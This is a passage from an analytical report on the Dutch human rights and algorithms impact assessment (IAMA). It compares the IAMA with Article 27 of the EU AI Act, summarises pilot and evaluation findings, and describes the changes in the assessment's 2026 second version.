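| The process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | The system scores each application, and a caseworker sees the score before deciding |
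| How long and how often it will use the system | For every new application, over two years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants and their families, including people with irregular incomes |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful refusals, and delays for people with unusual paperwork |
| Human oversight | Caseworkers learn how the score can fail and may overrule it |
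| Measures if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | A named manager suspends the system, staff reopen refused cases, and applicants can complain to a separate office |

The municipality must update the information when it considers one of these elements to have changed. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider has already done. This saves work, but a provider in another country may know little about the people who apply for assistance in this municipality.

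Article 27 then requires the municipality to notify the market surveillance authority, the national supervisor, of the results and submit a completed template. The municipality may be exempt if the authority has admitted the system under an emergency procedure, for instance for reasons of public security. Version 1 of the IAMA had no comparable duty to send the results to an outsider. Article 27 does not make the municipality wait for the supervisor's approval.

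In other respects Article 27 is less demanding than the IAMA. None of the six elements requires the municipality to compare the system with a less harmful method, or to decide whether its aims justify the harm. The municipality could describe the wrongful refusals accurately, set up a complaints office and go ahead with the system. Other laws may still forbid it, but the municipality would have to check those separately.

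The AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision, while the IAMA also covers algorithms with rules written by people. Some profiling software falls outside the Act, and the Interior Ministry is helping to develop a separate Dutch standard for testing such software for bias and discrimination. A government body that did only what Article 27 requires could therefore leave some of its riskier algorithms unassessed.

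### Did the IAMA influence the EU law?

Schäfer and Muis presented the IAMA at an event of the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, also on behalf of Gerards and Vankan. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the group, had invited them. The other speakers included Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch state secretary for digitalisation, and the Czech deputy prime minister, Ivan Bartoš. The presentation thus reached an audience with some influence during the negotiations on the AI Act.

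According to Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School was invited to the European Parliament*, the two spoke "for inspiration". The article also describes a fundamental rights assessment as already likely to appear in the final Act. The idea therefore cannot have begun with the talk, though politicians may have known the IAMA from earlier contacts.

Neither this account nor the later interview with Schäfer and Muis identifies an amendment that borrowed from the IAMA or a negotiator who credited it. The wording of Article 27 also provides little evidence of influence. Both instruments cover a system's purpose, the people it affects and human oversight, but almost any sensible assessment would. Article 27's six elements do not include the distinctive parts of the IAMA, the grading of seriousness and the balancing of harm against aims. The IAMA may have shown legislators that such an assessment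 was workable, but there is no proof that it shaped the text.

The evidence for influence elsewhere is somewhat better. Utrecht University reports that Norway's anti-discrimination ombudsman used the IAMA as input for a guide on discrimination in technology. Schäfer goes further and says the Norwegian guidelines build directly on it. In Austria, the *Leitfaden Digitale Verwaltung*, a guide for civil servants from the federal ministry BMKÖS, has short sections on the IAMA and DEDA. Muis counts Austria among the countries that use the IAMA, along with Norway, Finland and Italy, but the Austrian guide shows only that officials there can read about it.

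### A later starting date

When Van Marum wrote to the Senate in December 2025, he expected the duty under Article 27 to begin on 3 August 2026, but it did not. The EU had amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the digital omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including the Article 27 assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027. The legislators attributed the wider changes to delays in technical standards and in setting up national supervision, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

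The original text described the fundamental rights assessment as a complement to the DPIA. The new wording lets an organisation refer to relevant parts of its DPIA or copy them into the new assessment. This should reduce duplicate work, but a team that copies too freely could neglect harms that a DPIA does not cover.

The EU's AI Office must supply the template for the questionnaire. In 2026 the Interior Ministry was still waiting for it and expected it around the middle of the year. It is unclear whether the AI Office has issued it since. The ministry had already included the requirements of Article 27 in the updated IAMA and planned to integrate its online form with the template where possible.

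If a high-risk system is already in use before December 2027, the Act generally applies only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A benefits agency that starts using such a system in November 2027 could therefore have until 2030 to comply, while one that starts in January 2028 must complete its assessment before using it. How the 2030 deadline fits with Article 27 is not entirely clear, because the duty to assess applies to a system's first use, which would have been years earlier.

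The delay also means that central government will have to rely on the cabinet's 2022 agreement, which was meant to anticipate the European duty, for sixteen months longer than planned. The agreement still does not cover municipalities.

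## What practice showed and how the assessment was rewritten, 2023 to 2026

While politicians debated whether to make the IAMA mandatory, the Interior Ministry commissioned fifteen pilots to promote version 1 and find out how officials coped with it. Utrecht University guided eight. The Rijks ICT Gilde (national ICT guild), a group of ministry technology specialists who work on loan to other government bodies, guided the other seven.

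### Fifteen pilots with volunteers

The ministry at first invited only municipalities to join the pilots. Too few applied, so it admitted other organisations and still had trouble filling the places. Eight pilots took place in municipalities, including two in The Hague. The other participants included the tax authority, the military police, the Education Inspectorate and two provinces. In *FRAIA in action*, Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) suggest that many organisations did not know the IAMA, had no suitable algorithm or could not spare the staff.

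A pilot normally took five hours, with two two-hour sessions on Parts 1 to 3 and a final hour on Part 4, the rights test. A facilitator kept the discussion moving while someone typed the answers into the form on a shared screen. An hour is very little for a test that the team has to repeat for every right, even with the preparatory work that facilitators sometimes did. The guild also warned organisations on its intake form not to expect a full, in-depth assessment. The pilots are therefore better evidence of how officials respond to the IAMA than of how well they can complete it.

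Participants who had doubted the IAMA's usefulness were always pleasantly surprised afterwards, according to Straatman and colleagues. They valued hearing how colleagues from other disciplines had made their decisions. Outside developers who attended also found the sessions instructive, although several pointed out that they would have to bill the client for the time.

There were also plenty of complaints that the process was slow, that it was hard to find a time when everyone could attend, and that some questions seemed unclear or irrelevant. Groups ranged from three to twenty people. In the large ones, some people had little to contribute, and one participant said, "I have been told to attend these sessions, but I don't really understand why." Some small groups had no one to ask critical questions. The facilitators disagreed about the ideal size but eventually recommended four to eight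 people.

Choosing a case was also difficult. Some organisations did not know whether their technology counted as an algorithm or affected a fundamental right. Finding out whether it affects a right is part of the IAMA's purpose, but they did not want to go through the whole form for an algorithm that turned out to be harmless. All of them saw a need for a quick scan to determine whether a full assessment was worthwhile.

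Teams using version 1 often could not tell when an answer was good enough, because it had no guidelines for this. What counts as good enough depends on who will read the form and why, which not every organisation had considered. The facilitators worried that teams would treat the form as a box to tick. They saw a bad outcome as a reason to revise or stop the algorithm, but did not think a good one gave permission to use it. That distinction will be hard to maintain if completing the assessment becomes a condition for deployment.

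The praise should be discounted somewhat. Two of the report's seven authors, including Muis, worked at the university that developed the IAMA, and the other five worked for the ministry's own guild. The two organisations that ran the sessions also collected the feedback, much as Data School had done with DEDA. The report acknowledges that the volunteers were already motivated and were less likely to submit a very risky or controversial algorithm. The complaints are more credible, since the authors had little reason to exaggerate them.

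Julia Straatman of Data School said in *FRAIA in Action*, a Dutch government interview about the pilots, that an IAMA often remains a "one-off exercise". She considered Rotterdam a good example of how to avoid this. The city does a quick scan of every algorithm to decide whether it needs an IAMA, and someone must approve the results and answer for them.

In *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst (2025) drew on the fifteen assessments they had facilitated to make recommendations for practitioners. They called for an informal community to share practical advice, which pilot participants had also wanted. Such a community could give teams a better idea of what a good answer looks like, but only if organisations show each other their completed forms. In 2026 evaluators found that organisations were still very reluctant to do so.

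### Ten completed forms

Satisfied participants can still produce a poor assessment, so it was useful that the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners examined completed forms for the ministry. For the consultancy's report, dated 26 February 2026, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) received ten version 1 forms from five government organisations. The algorithms ranged from simple decision trees to generative AI.

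The evaluators judged the answers to all 57 questions on each form. A complete answer covered every element of the question and gave reasons. A sufficient answer mentioned the main elements but hardly supported them, and an incomplete one was missing, was irrelevant or left out parts of the question. The evaluators mostly used "other" for answers they could not read because the PDF had cut them off.

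| Part | Questions | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Why | 8 | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2: What | 23 | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3: How | 19 | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4: Rights test | 7 | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |
| All parts, weighted by number of questions | 57 | 47% | 17% | 30% | 6% |

These averages combine two very different groups of forms. Four forms were of high quality, with reasoned answers to nearly all the questions. The other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. The scores are also somewhat generous, because the evaluators gave credit for information they found in the six privacy assessments that came with the forms.

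Part 2 had the worst scores, partly because its questions are technical and overlap, so teams left some blank or referred to an earlier answer. Teams also understood key terms differently. When the form asked about bias, some described the quality of their data, as if good data could not be biased. Part 3 had the best scores, but when asked how open they could be about the algorithm, several teams wrote little more than "very open".

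### Why the rights test went wrong

The forms differed most in Part 4. A few contained careful, consistent arguments, while others contained hardly any reasons. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford outside specialist advice.

Four of the five had appointed someone to guide the process, but Blijden and colleagues could not consistently link this guidance to better forms. The guidance mostly concerned how to run the sessions, and a good moderator can get a team talking but cannot supply legal knowledge that nobody in the room has. This qualifies the case for facilitation that the pilot report and the Spanish consumer organisation CECU had made.

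The privacy assessments, by contrast, were all reasonable to excellent, and sometimes a thorough one accompanied a hastily completed IAMA. Organisations know data protection law better and can consult the regulator's guidance. This suggests officials can handle a demanding legal assessment when they know what a good answer looks like.

Necessity was the step teams most often left incomplete, because they had not examined alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. Some justified the algorithm's effectiveness only by comparing it with the previous way of working, but an algorithm can improve on the old method and still fail to achieve its aim. In three forms it was unclear from the start what problem the algorithm should solve, which made it difficult to judge whether the algorithm was necessary. A team that had not established which rights the algorithm affected and how seriously could not make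 a convincing case in the final balancing.

Teams also tended to look at the algorithm from the organisation's point of view instead of the citizen's. Participants argued from their own positions and sometimes moved quickly to how the algorithm would benefit fundamental rights. Discussion between disciplines had worked fairly well in the earlier parts but was less useful here, which weakens version 1's main safeguard against a team choosing whichever colour grade suited it.

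Blijden and colleagues add that a useful discussion can still result in a poorly completed form. All five organisations said the IAMA had started an ethical conversation that had hardly taken place before. One specialist can also write an excellent form in an organisation where nobody else thinks about the subject. This is a fair defence of the IAMA as a way to educate staff, but it does not help a council member or citizen who has only the form to judge by.

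The evaluation covered ten forms, too few to represent Dutch government as a whole. Organisations volunteered the forms, so they may have sent their better ones. The evaluators checked only whether each answer fitted the question and the rest of the form, and did not compare it with the actual algorithm, so a well-argued but false answer could count as complete.

### Effects on actual algorithms

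Neither the pilot report nor the evaluation names an algorithm that an organisation changed or dropped because of an IAMA. The closest evidence comes from some pilots in which the team found no infringement of fundamental rights but did find ethical problems serious enough that it had to review the case with the people responsible. Straatman and colleagues do not describe the algorithms or what the organisations decided.

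Both studies protected the participants' anonymity, which made it hard to report individual cases. Utrecht's facilitators also do not normally have access to the completed form. Blijden and colleagues planned to ask the organisations whether an IAMA had ever led them to conclude that they could not use an algorithm, but their report does not include the answers.

Timing may also have limited the effects. In almost all the pilots, the organisation had already developed the algorithm or put it into use. Organisations told the evaluators that assessing an existing algorithm felt like overdue maintenance, and that the IAMA makes more difference during development, when a team can still change things. This is plausible, and it would mean that the pilots mostly tested the IAMA when it was least likely to change anything.

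### What is new in version 2

Data School was rewriting the IAMA while the evaluators worked. Version 2 came out in February 2026, after they had finished their draft, so they did not assess it. Gerards, Muis, Straatman, Vankan and Max Boiten wrote the new version. It credits Schäfer only for version 1 and does not explain why he is not an author of version 2.

In *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026) describe version 2 as a streamlined update based on users' feedback and the requirements of Article 27. Icons mark the questions that correspond to that article. Organisations do not have to redo assessments they completed with version 1.

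Part 1 now includes a check for AI systems that the AI Act prohibits. Examples are systems that cause harm by exploiting people's age or disability, and social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate disadvantages. If the algorithm is prohibited, the assessment ends there.

The explanations are now in a separate document, Gerards, Muis and colleagues' *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), which adds guidance on generative AI. A government body usually buys a generative model ready-made and cannot inspect the training data. The authors therefore advise the team to define a concrete use, because a chatbot that could do almost anything has no clear aim to test it against. The team should then check the output for bias, such as pictures in which nurses are always women, and consider how to keep staff from using the model for other purposes.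 This guidance is sensible, but it does not specify how much output to examine or how much bias is too much.

The largest change is in the rights test. Version 1 already had a step for specific legislation. In version 2, a lawyer first works through the AI Act, data protection law, equal-treatment law, other relevant legislation and court rulings. The team applies the general test of seriousness, suitability and necessity only where these do not settle the question. Existing procedural law will probably settle whether an algorithm that helps set the amount of a fine protects people's procedural rights. Public health law offers less guidance on an algorithm that detects health risks, so the team may need the general test.

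The authors illustrate that test with an algorithm that uses data on people's sexual behaviour to predict whether their blood could carry an infection such as HIV. The infringement is serious because sexual identity is close to the core of the right to privacy and anyone the algorithm rejects cannot donate at all. The team would need thorough research into whether the algorithm makes donated blood safer, and would also have to consider alternatives. A questionnaire is probably about as intrusive, but a sufficiently reliable test for infections would be preferable even if it cost slightly more.

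The team must stop and rethink its plan if using the algorithm would be unreasonable given its expected effectiveness and the seriousness of the infringement. The same applies after the questions on necessity. The explanation is also firmer about subsidiarity than version 1. An algorithm that seriously infringes a right is not necessary if a realistic and less harmful alternative exists.

The final balancing has moved to a new Part 5. There the team weighs the interests the algorithm serves against those it harms, lists the remaining risks, and writes advice on whether to use the algorithm and under what conditions. A responsible official or politician then decides, and must explicitly accept or reject those risks.

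### Old faults and the new form

Version 2 addresses many of the problems that users and evaluators found, though rarely in full.

| Problem with version 1 | Change in version 2 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations did not know which algorithms to assess | A clearer scope: impactful algorithms and high-risk AI | There is still no quick scan |
| Six of ten forms did not explain who was responsible after development | Separate boxes for development, use and maintenance | Teams still have to fill them in properly |
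| Teams confused bias with poor data quality | An explanation of bias with examples | Bias in ready-made generative models is hard to predict |
| Teams did not examine alternatives | Separate questions about other methods and possible adjustments, followed by a point at which the team may have to stop | The team itself decides what is reasonable |
| Nobody knew when an answer was good enough | More examples, and action points for questions the team cannot yet answer | There is no standard for a sufficient answer |
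| The form was long and repetitive | Explanations in a separate document, and 18 questions in Part 2 instead of 23 | The total has risen from 57 questions to 68, plus three closing tasks |

Teams can skip some of the 68 questions. If people wrote the algorithm's rules and existing law settles every rights issue, 55 remain, hardly fewer than before. Editing mistakes also swapped two references, so the question about harm to affected groups refers to the list of values the algorithm may promote, and the question about benefits refers to the list of values at risk.

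The shortage of legal expertise will probably matter more under version 2. An ordinary government lawyer may be better suited to applying legislation and court rulings than to an open-ended balancing exercise, but somebody has to know which rulings are relevant. Gerards and colleagues call a lawyer who can research fundamental rights indispensable. Yet their list of participants allows a privacy officer or data protection officer to fill that role, and privacy is the field that organisations already handled well. If that person wrongly concludes that existing law permits the infringement, the team can skip the detailed questions about alternatives, leaving only a general question in Part 5 about how necessary the algorithm is.

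Blijden and colleagues recommended guidelines and sample answers for fields such as fraud and education, which the ministry could develop with the data protection authority and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. These would help organisations that cannot hire a specialist.

Version 2 brings in more technical knowledge. A data scientist is now part of the core team, and at least two people who understand the technology should always be present. This makes it less likely that a team will discuss rights without anyone who knows the algorithm's error rates.

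Citizens have gained less. The team must now identify the groups affected, describe the risks to them and explain whether they have a say, but it can answer that they have none. Interest groups and citizens' representatives may join the assessment or contribute separately, but neither is compulsory. Part 5 lists the organisation's own costs alongside fundamental rights among the interests to weigh, so Mantelero's objection to putting rights on the same level as other interests still applies.

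Much of his objection about likelihood also still stands. The team now selects the rights that the algorithm will realistically affect, but likelihood is still not a factor in the grade. In the final balance, the team has to estimate how likely the algorithm is to deliver its benefits, but the form has no matching question about the likelihood of harm.
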